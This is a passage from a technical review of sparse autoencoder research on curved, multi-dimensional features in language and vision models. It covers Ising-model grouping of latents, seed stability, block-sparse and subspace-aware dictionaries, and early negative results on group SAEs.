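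These clusters are topics, probably in part because the block is long. A weekday and a price in the same news story will often fall within 256 tokens of each other, but they rarely share a token. To test whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions, Li and colleagues clustered the same latents by decoder cosine and measured the agreement between the two sets of clusters. Clusters based on the phi coefficient agreed best, at 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. That rules out chance, though with so many latents even a modest agreement can be that many standard deviations above it. Direction and firing are therefore related at the scale of topics, but within one manifold they can be completely unrelated.

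### Latents that never fire together

Suppose that a circle is present on 10% of tokens and that four latents tile it, with exactly one firing each time. Each latent fires on 2.5% of tokens, and no two ever fire together. The correlation between any two is

(0 − 0.025²) / (0.025 × 0.975) = −0.026

This is the lowest possible correlation between two latents that each fire on 2.5% of tokens, but it is so close to zero that a search for strong correlations would miss it. If the two latents were independent, they would fire together about 625 times in a million tokens, but they never do.

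Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists have used since 2006 to describe which neurons fire together. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives every pattern s of firing and silence a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over all individual latents. The number hᵢ, called a field, accounts for how often latent i fires overall. A latent that is active on nearly every token gets a large field, so the model doesn't need to couple it to everything else. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two latents. The product sᵢsⱼ is +1 when both fire or both are silent, and −1 when only one fires, so a positive coupling makes agreement more likely and a negative coupling makes it less likely. With the state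 of every other latent held fixed,

4Jᵢⱼ = ln [P(both fire) × P(neither fires) / (P(only i fires) × P(only j fires))]

The coupling is zero exactly when, given all the other latents, knowing whether i fires gives no information about whether j fires.

Holding the other latents fixed removes indirect correlations. For example, a latent for Tuesday and a latent for low temperatures might be correlated only because both tend to fire in weather forecasts. If the SAE also has a latent for weather forecasts, the model can account for the correlation through that latent. Otherwise, the effect of the topic remains in the coupling between the Tuesday and low-temperature latents.

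For the four latents on the circle, the chance that both fire is zero, so the logarithm is minus infinity. Real latents are noisier than that. If two of them fired together on one token in a million, the coupling would be

¼ ln(0.000001 × 0.9 / 0.025²) = −1.6

By comparison, two latents that each fire on 2.5% of tokens and have a correlation of +0.026 fire together twice as often as they would by chance. If no other latents are involved, their coupling is only about 0.19. So correlations of the same size can correspond to very different couplings.

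The next table compares affinities for several pairs of latents. The circle is present on 10% of tokens in every case except the last. The exact code is the set u, −u, v and −v, in which two latents fire at almost every point.

| Pair of latents | Decoder cosine | Jaccard similarity | Correlation of firing | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and v in the exact code | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 | Positive |
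| u and −u in the exact code | −1 | 0 | −0.05 | Negative |
| Neighbours among 4 latents that fire one at a time | 0 | 0 | −0.026 | Strongly negative |
| Neighbours among 32 latents that fire one at a time | 0.98 | 0 | −0.003 | Strongly negative |
| Unrelated latents, each firing on 2.5% of tokens | About 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Only the coupling separates all four related pairs from the unrelated pair. Decoder cosine easily detects the 32-latent tiling but does not detect the four-latent one. Jaccard similarity is lower for the latents that tile the circle than for the unrelated pair.

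### Fitting the couplings

Calculating the exact probability of a pattern requires a sum over all 2ⁿ possible patterns of n latents, which is impossible for any dictionary of useful size. Bhalla and colleagues use a standard approximation called pseudo-likelihood. In place of the probability of the whole pattern, it takes the probability of each latent's state given all the others and multiplies these together. Under the Ising model each one has a simple form:

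P(sᵢ = +1 given the rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)))

This is a logistic regression that predicts whether one latent fires from the states of the others. The researchers fit all the regressions together with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, and require Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ to be equal. A regularisation penalty limits the size of the couplings, which keeps them finite for pairs that never fire together. They set the penalty's strength using the extended Bayesian information criterion, which weighs how well the model fits against how many couplings it uses.

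They then cluster the latents with Louvain community detection, an algorithm that finds groups whose members are linked more strongly than chance would predict. It uses the absolute values of the couplings, so two latents that strongly exclude each other can be grouped just as easily as two that always fire together. Finally, they check the principal components of each cluster's codes. If the cluster describes a low-dimensional manifold, a few components should account for most of the variance, with a sharp drop after them.

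The signs of the couplings within a cluster indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Capture gives mostly positive couplings and shattering gives mostly negative ones. Dilution gives a mixture, because latents for the same region fire together while those for distant regions exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in the cluster, which gives a score from −1 to +1. Four latents that fire one at a time score −1. The four latents that reconstruct a circle exactly score only 1/3, because four of their six pairs have positive couplings and the two opposite pairs have negative ones. An SAE with this exact code may therefore fail the test for capture, depending on where the researcher sets the threshold.

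A more serious difficulty is that the method works least well under dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues think is the typical case. They describe the SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B as showing dilution. They expect clear communities under capture and shattering but not under dilution, so they need the check on principal components.

The way an SAE limits firing can also create couplings. The theorem that equates a zero coupling with independence assumes that every firing pattern has some chance of occurring. A Top-k SAE violates this assumption because exactly k latents fire on each token, so the states of all but one latent determine the state of the last. Some negative couplings may therefore arise because each latent that fires leaves fewer places for the others. Bhalla and colleagues applied the full method to Llama with a BatchTopK SAE, which loosens the constraint by spreading the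 limit over a batch of tokens.

That SAE had 32,768 latents, which gives about 537 million possible couplings, and Bhalla and colleagues don't explain how they fitted so many. Also, if two rare latents never fire together, that is weak evidence that they exclude each other unless the sample of text is enormous. With 64 latents active per token, the average latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens, so two independent latents of that frequency would fire together about four times in a million tokens. Two independent latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens would fire together only once in 100 million.

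The model also does not include how strongly a latent fires. For a circle in the exact code, the on/off pattern identifies the quarter of the circle in which a point lies, but finding its angle requires the strengths. This is harmless if the pattern is used only to form clusters, because the partial reconstruction restores the strengths. But on/off patterns may also represent meaning imperfectly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that controlled changes to the meaning of a text did not match the changes in its set of active latents. Cosine similarity also agreed better with human judgements of how concepts are related than overlap between these sets did.

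### Five affinities on nine latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared five affinities on Llama:

- the cosine between decoder directions
- the probability that one latent fires given that the other does
- the correlation between firing strengths
- pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two latents fire together than chance predicts
- the Ising coupling

The researchers used labelled sentences to choose the top three latents for each of three manifolds: colours, days of the week and temperature. A good affinity measure should sort the nine latents back into these three groups. Ising couplings and conditional firing probability gave the clearest groups, while decoder cosine and the correlation between activation strengths did not recover them. They conclude that belonging to a manifold depends on when latents fire and has little to do with their decoder directions.

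This is little evidence for such a general conclusion. Nine latents give nine pairs within a manifold and 27 pairs across manifolds, and the researchers judged the result by looking at the matrices. Colours, weekdays and temperatures are also easy to tell apart, because most sentences that mention one don't mention the others. A harder test would include concepts that often appear together, such as months and temperatures.

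The choice of latents may also have put cosine at a disadvantage. If the researchers used the same greedy selection as in their test of capture, they chose each latent after the first for the variance it explained beyond the earlier ones. That favours latents with dissimilar directions, which cosine scores as unrelated. A sample that included near-duplicates and close neighbours would have suited cosine better.

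Conditional firing probability, which can be computed by counting, did about as well as the Ising model. This probability is zero for latents that never fire together and nearly zero for latents from different manifolds, so it could not have grouped a shattered manifold. Its success suggests that the latents chosen for each manifold often fired together. The comparison therefore supports grouping latents by firing statistics rather than direction, but it doesn't test the Ising model on shattered manifolds, where it has the clearest advantage.

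Bhalla and colleagues then used the full method without labels and found a previously unknown manifold concerning uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call grouping a workaround, mainly because some latents respond to more than one thing. Louvain clustering puts each latent in exactly one cluster. If a latent for years ending in 7 also fires on prices ending in 7, the algorithm must group it either with the years, which adds points unrelated to dates, or with the prices, which leaves gaps in the curve of years. Its couplings to both sets of latents may even lead the algorithm to merge them. A better algorithm would not remove the problem entirely, since the clusters can only be as clean as the latents that training produced. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping the best tool available until researchers have dictionaries that treat whole geometric objects as their units.

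### Reading the shape of a cluster

Even with the right latents, the shape depends on what the researcher plots. Engels and colleagues plotted the partial reconstruction x̂(C), and Clarke and colleagues applied principal component analysis directly to the firing strengths. Bhalla and colleagues tried both partial reconstructions and firing strengths on the days and colours, again with three latents each. They also projected the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the cluster's decoder directions. This projection came closest to the shape in the activations themselves.

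The projection has an advantage when a cluster is incomplete. Three latents can span the right subspace but fire on only part of the manifold, which leaves gaps in the partial reconstruction but not in the projection. However, the projection also includes everything else the activation contains in those directions. This matters in ordinary text, but hardly at all in sentences that differ only in the day or the colour.

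Gupta and colleagues measured how the preceding text shifts weekday activations. They took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, replaced that day with each of the other six, and projected the activations onto the plane of the weekday circle. The preceding text mostly moved all seven days together, without changing their arrangement. After the researchers subtracted the average of each excerpt's seven versions, the points formed seven separate groups, and the scatter within each day was 0.23 times the radius. Without this subtraction, shifts unrelated to the day would blur the circle. A partial reconstruction might avoid some of this blurring because other latents can account for the rest of the text, but only if the encoder correctly separates the day from that text.

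### Different seeds, similar subspaces

If individual latents are somewhat arbitrary pieces of a larger feature, training the same SAE again should produce different pieces of that feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. All had 16,384 latents with 64 active per token, were trained on the same data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting values. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own decoder direction.

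On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. It rose with the number of latents allowed to fire, from 5% with 32 active latents to 12% with 80. In SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty, less than 1% of latents were unstable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter constraint leaves an SAE with fewer equally good ways to divide up the same region.

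Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across SAEs, but the subspace they occupied did. Their decoder directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main dimensions found in one SAE also accurately described the unstable directions in the others.

An SAE can find roughly the right subspace even when the directions it picks inside that subspace depend on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with synthetic activations generated from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, but the subspaces they spanned were much more similar across runs than random subspaces would be.

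These results support interpreting latents in groups, but the evidence for curved features is indirect. In GPT-2, the recurring subspace comes from pooling all the unstable latents. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500 out of 768, far more than any one concept would need. Many of the unstable latents respond to rare surface patterns, such as words beginning with "Tro", and removing them has little effect on reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises from an arbitrary choice of directions within a shared subspace.

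Their matching rule would also miss the most obvious ambiguity on a circle, which is that the latents can be placed at any rotation. The rule's cosine threshold of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. If two SAEs each place four evenly spaced latents around the same circle, every latent in one is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other, whatever the rotation, so all of them would count as stable.

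The comparison by Bhalla and colleagues is more directly relevant to curved features, because their SAEs for Llama had different decoder directions but similar codes for points on a given manifold. However, those SAEs differed in type and size, and the researchers used labelled sentences to identify the manifolds. Neither study tested whether clustering the latents of two SAEs without labels would produce the same clusters.

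## Training a dictionary in blocks

Block-sparse training decides which directions belong together before it learns where they point. It divides the code into G blocks of b numbers each. So zⱼ is now a short vector rather than a single number, and Dⱼ is a d × b matrix whose columns are the block's b directions. The decoder adds up the blocks:

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … (one term for each of the G blocks)

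Each block can contribute any point in the flat subspace that its columns span. What remains is to decide which blocks fire.

### Counting blocks instead of latents

Suppose one block has the columns u and v of the weekday circle, with radius 1. Its code is (1, 0) for Monday and (0.62, 0.78) for Tuesday. There are four ways to measure how much activity these codes contain:

| Measure | What it computes | Monday | Tuesday |
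|---|---|---|---|
| ‖z‖₀ | Number of nonzero entries | 1 | 2 |
| ‖z‖₁ | Sum of the entries' sizes | 1 | 1.4 |
| ‖z‖₂,₀ | Number of blocks that are not all zero | 1 | 1 |
| ‖z‖₂,₁ | Sum of the blocks' lengths | 1 | 1 |

The 2 in the last two names means that each block is measured by its Euclidean length. The second subscript is 0 for counting the blocks whose length isn't zero and 1 for adding the lengths up. The first two measures are higher for Tuesday than for Monday, although the weekday feature is equally present in both. Because of this difference, extra directions can reduce an ℓ1 penalty. The block measures have the same value all the way round the circle.

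A block's length is also the only thing that may sensibly decide whether it fires. The columns u and v are an arbitrary choice of axes for the plane. If both turn by 30 degrees, Tuesday's code becomes (0.93, 0.37), but the block still contributes the same point. In general, for any rotation Q,

Dⱼzⱼ = (DⱼQᵀ)(Qzⱼ)

so the reconstruction is the same whichever axes the block uses. A selection rule that gave different answers for zⱼ and Qzⱼ would depend on the axes rather than the feature. Since a rotation can turn zⱼ into any other vector of equal length, a rule that ignores rotations can use only the length. Fel and colleagues conclude that the basic unit is the subspace, not any particular set of directions in it.

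This rules out a ReLU on the individual coordinates. With perpendicular columns, a ReLU would confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane and a three-dimensional block to an eighth of its space. On the weekday circle, that quarter contains only Monday and Tuesday. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered in every version they built, but that other implementation choices mattered less than block sparsity itself.

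A single coordinate of a block has no meaning of its own, because another training run could produce the same plane with different axes. Fel and colleagues therefore interpret a block using its length and the principal components of its contributions.

### Where the block penalty comes from

Fel and colleagues derive the penalty ‖z‖₂,₀ from a model of how activations arise. They start from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed and also assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions, with b much smaller than d. They expect trained networks to satisfy this assumption because features that are active together interfere with each other if the dimensions of their subspaces add up to more than d.

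In this model, an activation is

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every dimension. Each block has what statisticians call a spike-and-slab prior. With probability 1 − p the block is exactly zero, which is the spike. With probability p its coordinates fall anywhere in a ball of radius R, all points being equally likely, which is the slab. Blocks switch on independently of one another, and the matrices Dⱼ are known.

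The maximum a posteriori code is the most probable z for a given x. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a code is, up to a constant, the sum of two terms:

- The log-likelihood, which is −‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) because the noise is Gaussian.
- The log-prior, to which a silent block contributes ln(1 − p) and a firing block contributes ln p − ln V. V is the volume of the ball, and a uniform distribution over the ball has density 1/V.

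Switching a block on therefore lowers the log-prior by ln[(1 − p)V/p], wherever in the ball its coordinates lie. Reversing the signs, dropping constants and multiplying by σ² turns the search for the most probable code into minimising

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₂,₀, where λ = σ² ln[(1 − p)V/p]

over codes whose blocks all lie inside the ball. The penalty counts firing blocks and ignores the coordinates inside them.

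Take p = 0.01 and R = 3. A three-dimensional ball of radius 3 has a volume of 113.1, so one three-dimensional block costs

σ² ln(99 × 113.1) = 9.3σ²

If three separate scalars described the same feature, each would have its own spike and its own slab, an interval of length 6 from −3 to 3. Each would add a penalty of σ² ln(99 × 6) = 6.4σ², for a total of 19.2σ². The block's penalty is 9.8σ² lower, nearly all because it includes the factor of 99 once instead of three times. The scalars include the factor three times because three independent events of probability 0.01 coincide only once in a million activations. The difference is the same for every R, since the volume of the block's slab and the product of the three interval lengths both grow as R³.

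The individual penalties do depend on R. At R = 3, a feature that needs only one dimension has a penalty of 9.3σ² in a three-dimensional block and 6.4σ² as a scalar. The two spare coordinates are worth having only if they reduce the squared error by at least 5.9σ². Fel and colleagues describe the general rule: a feature gets b dimensions only if they improve reconstruction enough to justify using them.

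The same count appears if the flat slab is replaced with a Gaussian one, along with a penalty on the squared length of each firing block. If the prior instead falls off exponentially with a block's length, the penalty becomes ‖z‖₂,₁.

The derivation assumes that a feature's coordinates switch on together. A penalty on the number of blocks follows almost immediately from putting that assumption in the prior, so the result makes the assumption explicit but gives no evidence that networks satisfy it. The prior also matches the feature's subspace rather than its manifold. The weekday circle is a thin curve in its plane, but the slab makes every point of the disc equally likely, including the empty middle. The prior also treats features as switching on independently, but real features don't, since weekdays and months often occur in the same sentence.

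Finding the best code exactly is also impractical, because there are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 20 blocks out of 4,096 and the general problem is NP-hard. A usable method has to approximate the choice of blocks.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues built three such approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Each computes a code in one pass, allows negative coordinates, and uses the decoder above.

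| | Vanilla | Grassmannian | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | zⱼ = Eⱼx + eⱼ | zⱼ = γDⱼᵀx | zⱼ = Eⱼx + eⱼ |
| Blocks that fire | The k longest | The k longest | Every block longer than its threshold θⱼ |
| Coordinates of a firing block | Unchanged | Unchanged | Scaled down so that the length falls by θⱼ |
| Main loss | ‖x − x̂‖² | ‖x − x̂‖² | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₂,₁ |

The vanilla featurizer is the direct counterpart of a Top-k SAE, with k counting blocks. Its decoder matrices need a size limit. Without one, training could double a block's code and halve its directions, which would move the block up the ranking without changing its contribution. Fel and colleagues therefore require the squared entries of each Dⱼ to sum to at most 1. They initialize each encoder matrix as a scaled copy of Dⱼᵀ, which removes most dead blocks (blocks that never fire).

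The Grassmannian featurizer is named after the Grassmannian, the space of all b-dimensional subspaces of a larger space. The columns of each Dⱼ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so none duplicates another. Dⱼ also serves as the block's encoder, since Dⱼᵀx gives the coordinates of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. A single learned number, γ, rescales the codes of all blocks. Selection thus keeps the k subspaces onto which the activation has the longest projections. Gradient updates gradually make the columns less perpendicular, so they are corrected with a QR decomposition, a standard way to make vectors perpendicular. Fel and colleagues found that doing this every 20 steps was enough.

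The group lasso featurizer uses a penalty that Yuan and Lin introduced for regression in 2006. After the encoder, it applies a block soft-threshold:

zⱼ → max(1 − θⱼ/‖zⱼ‖, 0) · zⱼ

Each block has its own learned threshold, θⱼ. Blocks shorter than their threshold become zero, and longer ones shrink without changing direction. The number of firing blocks can vary between activations, which is harder to control than a fixed k. Fel and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only while the number of firing blocks is above a target. They regard this schedule as a practical device and leave a more principled version to future work.

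An auxiliary loss term trains the k longest of the blocks that didn't fire to reconstruct what the firing blocks left unexplained, so that blocks that narrowly miss selection still learn. For their main experiments, the researchers trained 288 featurizers, 96 of each kind, on the 768-dimensional activations of the vision model DINOv3. These had between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks, block sizes from 1 to 32, and between 8 and 64 firing blocks. Reconstruction improved every time block size increased, so it couldn't show which size was right, and the researchers used description length instead.

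### One forward pass

A small example shows how selection works. Let activations have four dimensions, and let a Grassmannian featurizer with γ = 1 have three blocks of two directions, of which two may fire. Block A covers the first two dimensions and block B the last two. Block C has the columns (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2, so it overlaps with both. The activation is the sum of Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43) in block A, and a second feature at (0.30, −0.40) in block B:

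x = (−0.90, 0.43, 0.30, −0.40)

| Block | Code Dⱼᵀx | Length | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | (0.30, −0.40) | 0.50 | Yes |
| C | (−0.42, 0.02) | 0.42 | No |

The decoder adds the contributions of A and B and reproduces x exactly. The two firing blocks use four coordinates. If the featurizer instead kept the four coordinates largest in magnitude, regardless of block, it would keep −0.90, 0.43, −0.42 and −0.40. It would lose half of the second feature's code and add a coordinate from block C, which does not contribute to this activation. The reconstruction would be (−1.20, 0.43, −0.30, −0.40), with the wrong sign in the third dimension.

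Applying the block soft-threshold to the same codes, with every θⱼ at 0.45, sets block C to zero, shrinks block B to a length of 0.05, and changes block A to (−0.49, 0.24). The vector for Thursday is shorter but still at 154 degrees. Shrinking each coordinate of the original block A code by 0.45 separately would give (−0.45, 0), which is at 180 degrees, halfway between Thursday and Friday.

Selection can also pick the wrong block. Suppose the second feature is weaker, at (0.10, −0.10). Block B then has a length of 0.14, but block C has a length of 0.61, nearly all of it from its overlap with Thursday, so blocks A and C fire and the second feature is lost. A greedy method would avoid this by choosing A and subtracting its contribution before comparing the other blocks. B would then have a length of 0.14 and C 0.10, so it would choose B. The featurizers rank all their blocks at once, which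 is faster but allows this error. The vanilla and group lasso versions can learn encoder weights that partly discount such overlaps, while the Grassmannian version has no separate encoder weights to do this.

### Letting a block use fewer dimensions

A fixed block size b is awkward if features differ in dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi address this with Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA). The encoder computes a vector Eⱼx for each block, and the s blocks with the longest vectors fire (Top-s gating). This is nearly the same as the vanilla featurizer. For GPT-2 small, they trained 4,096 blocks of six directions on 300 million tokens, with 20 blocks firing per token. For Mistral 7B, they trained 4,096 blocks of eight directions on 500 million tokens, with ten firing per token.

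The main difference is an additional penalty. SASA minimises the average over all activations of ‖x − x̂‖², plus

λ(‖D₁E₁‖∗ + ‖D₂E₂‖∗ + …)

The matrix product DⱼEⱼ maps an activation to the block's contribution. Its nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix transmits each of its independent directions. At most b singular values are nonzero, and the number of nonzero ones is the matrix's rank, which is how many dimensions the block uses. Penalising the sum pushes small singular values to zero, much as an ℓ1 penalty pushes weak latents to zero.

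Consider one direction along which a block's inputs have mean square v, and suppose the block reproduces that direction scaled by a factor w. The direction then adds

(1 − w)²v + λw

to the loss. The best factor is w = 1 − λ/(2v), or zero if v is less than λ/2. So the block keeps the directions in which its inputs vary a lot and drops the rest.

With this mechanism, a λ that trims spare dimensions from common features could delete real dimensions from rare ones. The average includes activations on which the block is inactive, so v is smaller for rarer features. For a circle of radius 1 that is always present, v is 0.5 along each axis. If the circle is present on one token in 1,000, v is 0.0005, and any λ of 0.001 or more would remove the block entirely.

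Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations with known subspaces. It lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks matched to eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9. The penalty therefore reduced rank selectively, but the effective rank of the blocks matched to one-dimensional features was still well above one.

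### When one block is provably best

The nuclear norm also discourages splitting a feature between blocks. Suppose the data contains only a circle of radius 1, one block fires at a time and λ is 0.1. If a single block handles every point, it reproduces both axes with w = 0.9, and the total loss is 0.19. If one block handles the points nearer the u axis and another handles those nearer the v axis, each block still needs both dimensions. The penalty then applies to four singular values instead of two, and the lowest possible loss is 0.33.

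Without the penalty, both arrangements reconstruct the circle perfectly, so both have zero loss. Selecting whole blocks lets one block hold the circle, but in this setting it doesn't favor one block over two. The vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers have no comparable penalty. In a full dictionary, their training still indirectly discourages splitting, because a second block used for the circle is unavailable for other features.

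Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this comparison. Their recovery theorem assumes the following:

- Each activation contains one feature and nothing else.
- The feature's points are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dᵢ dimensions, with dᵢ at least 2.
- The block size b is at least dᵢ.
- Exactly one block fires, so s = 1.
- λ is greater than zero and less than t²/dᵢ.

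At every global minimum of the average loss, almost every point then goes to the same block, and the outputs of that block's matrix DⱼEⱼ span exactly the feature's subspace. The proof compares ways of dividing the points among blocks. The total variance is the same for every division, and any block that receives a positive share of the points has some variance in all dᵢ directions. Using more than one block therefore raises the loss above its minimum.

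This is the opposite of the result for ℓ1 penalties, where adding directions to a complete basis always lowered the loss. The theorem covers the idealised weekday circle, but not a helix or any other curve that fills only part of its sphere. It describes the global minimum but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. SASA as trained also differs from the theorem's version by keeping decoder columns at length 1, adding an auxiliary loss to revive coordinates that have stopped firing and, on Mistral, selecting blocks across a whole batch during training.

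The condition that matters most is the first. Real activations are sums of many features, and the encoder has to pick out all the right blocks before any of them can be reconstructed properly. Dalili and Mahdavi leave this case outside the scope of their theorem. They cite an older guarantee for a greedy method that picks blocks one at a time. If the dictionary is known, its blocks have perpendicular columns of length 1 and there is no noise, the method finds every active block provided that

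s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest cosine between directions in two different blocks. With 20 active blocks, as in the GPT-2 model, μ would have to be below 0.026. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically reach a cosine of about 0.15, which would allow only three active blocks. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the greedy method may well succeed beyond it. But SASA's encoder ranks all blocks in one step, as in the example where block C displaced block B, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

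### A sum of blocks or a choice of region

Two other designs published in 2026 also use units with several dimensions. Francel's SMixAE, as Fel and colleagues describe it, first passes the activation through a linear layer and a leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of removing them. It then divides the output into groups called experts and compresses each group to a code of b numbers. It keeps only the codes with the largest norms across a batch, and the decoder expands each one through its expert's own matrix and then through a matrix that all experts share. The design is close to block sparsity, apart from the leaky ReLU and the selection across a batch. SMixAE recovered known manifolds better when Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each activation.

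Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use an older statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers. It describes activations as a collection of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it. To generate an activation, the model picks one region c at random and computes

x = μ_c + W_c z + ε

Here μ_c is the region's centre, W_c is a matrix with one column per direction, z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and ε is noise. Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise levels and region probabilities to make the observed activations as likely as possible. As with a block, the subspace spanned by W_c is meaningful but the matrix's individual columns aren't, because rotating them leaves the model unchanged.

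Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million activations for each. The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. A large concept such as emotions typically took several neighbouring regions, so the mixture also tiles a curved concept, but with flat patches instead of single directions.

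To decompose an activation, the model uses Bayes' rule to compute each region's responsibility, the probability that this region produced the activation. The responsibilities add up to 1, and the reconstruction is the average of the regions' predictions, weighted by responsibility. Fel and colleagues point out that this is a block model in which exactly one block is active. If two regions each have a responsibility of one half, they are equally likely to have produced the activation, but the model still assumes that only one of them did.

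Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). Two blocks reproduce it by adding their contributions. A mixture with one region for each feature can only average them, and with equal responsibilities it gives (0.5, 0.5). The mixture could learn an extra region for the combination, and a region with ten directions can represent a few features at once. But 1,000 features can form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four, whereas adding contributions needs only 1,000 blocks.

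How much this matters depends on whether activations are sums. Fel and colleagues tested the mixture on synthetic activations built as sums, which put it at a disadvantage. On real models, Shafran and colleagues found that pushing activations towards a region's centre usually steered the output better than SAE latents did, and steering this way doesn't require adding regions together. The mixture's subspaces may also be better than its way of combining them. Fel and colleagues took the subspaces learned from the synthetic sums, chose the few that best fitted each activation and fitted their contributions jointly. This recovered the known manifolds far better. They call it a heuristic because it abandons the assumption under which the mixture was trained.

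## How block training goes wrong

An early attempt to train sparse autoencoders with block sparsity had discouraging results. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann worked on it for about three months in the summer of 2024, and by May 2025 Engels had posted an account, *Negative Results on Group SAEs*. They started with an ordinary ReLU SAE and replaced the penalty ‖z‖₁ with ‖z‖₂,₁, the sum of the blocks' L2 norms. Earlier researchers had used the same penalty to find meaningful subspaces in images.

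### Sixteen hundred circles

The team first tried synthetic data, with 1,600 circles in a 200-dimensional space. Each circle was the set of points a cos θ + b sin θ, where a and b were random unit vectors. Since a and b were rarely exactly perpendicular, the circles were slightly stretched into ellipses. Each circle had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a data point, so a typical data point was the sum of points from 16 circles.

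For comparison, they trained two ordinary SAEs, with 8 and 16 latents per circle. Both found the planes of the circles but recovered only about half of the variance. The larger SAE placed about twice as many decoder directions in each plane as the smaller one, although four are enough and a good block dictionary would use no more than that.

They then trained blocks of two. Both directions in a block settled in the plane of the same circle, but they were copies of each other, because duplication lowers the penalty on the block's length. One direction firing at strength 1 gives the block a length of 1. Two copies firing at 0.5 each contribute the same vector, but the block's length is only √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so the penalty is 29% lower with no improvement in the reconstruction. The team fixed this by also penalizing positive dot products between directions in the same block, which made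 the directions perpendicular.

They never really solved the other problem, that several blocks shared each circle. Engels doesn't explain it, but non-negative firing strengths would make it unavoidable. A block with directions u and v would reach only a quarter of the circle. Adding a second block with −u and −v would cover the whole circle, but both blocks must then fire in two of the quarters, where the penalty averages 4/π ≈ 1.27 instead of 1. With four blocks, one for each quarter, the penalty is 1 everywhere, so it favours four blocks over two.

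Engels also tested whether training could repair a bad assignment. He trained on the synthetic data, shuffled the latents among the blocks and resumed training, but the latents did not regroup. The loss is lower when latents that fire together share a block, but gradient descent can't move a latent between blocks. It can only turn the latent's direction gradually from one circle towards another, and the loss would probably rise on the way. Engels thinks the first run succeeded because the data was simple enough for latents to learn their directions in the right blocks from the start, and he was less confident that this would happen with text.

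### Months in GPT-2

On layer 7 of GPT-2, the block version explained slightly more variance than a ReLU SAE at the same sparsity. In many blocks, the two latents fired on mostly the same tokens. Some of the planes looked interpretable, but Engels didn't see any very interesting multi-dimensional structure in them, and he thought clustering an ordinary SAE's latents might well have found the same examples.

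Engels then looked for the circle of months in sentences that ended in the name of a month. He picked the 25 latents that responded most and reconstructed the activations from those alone. The months formed a circle in the third and fourth principal components, both with blocks and with an ordinary SAE. The ordinary latents mostly fired on a single month, while many of the latents in blocks fired on several neighbouring months. About half of the 25 latents in the block version shared a block with another of the 25. Engels found this promising, but both models still needed many latents to span the plane of the months, as they did for the weekdays.

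Versions with a Top-k or gated encoder did not improve the explained variance, and Top-k did especially badly. The team also considered learning which latents belong together, because a fixed block size of two suits neither larger features nor single directions. Brinkmann tried treating runs of consecutive latents as blocks, without much success. Engels gave each item a position in a plane, then pulled items that appeared together to within 0.1 of each other and pushed the rest at least 1 apart. This sorted 100 items correctly when different groups never appeared together. When pairs appeared independently, each with probability 0.1, it still found the pairs, but chance co-occurrences bent the arrangement into a ring. Nobody on the team tried the simplest idea, which was to reassign latents periodically by Jaccard similarity.

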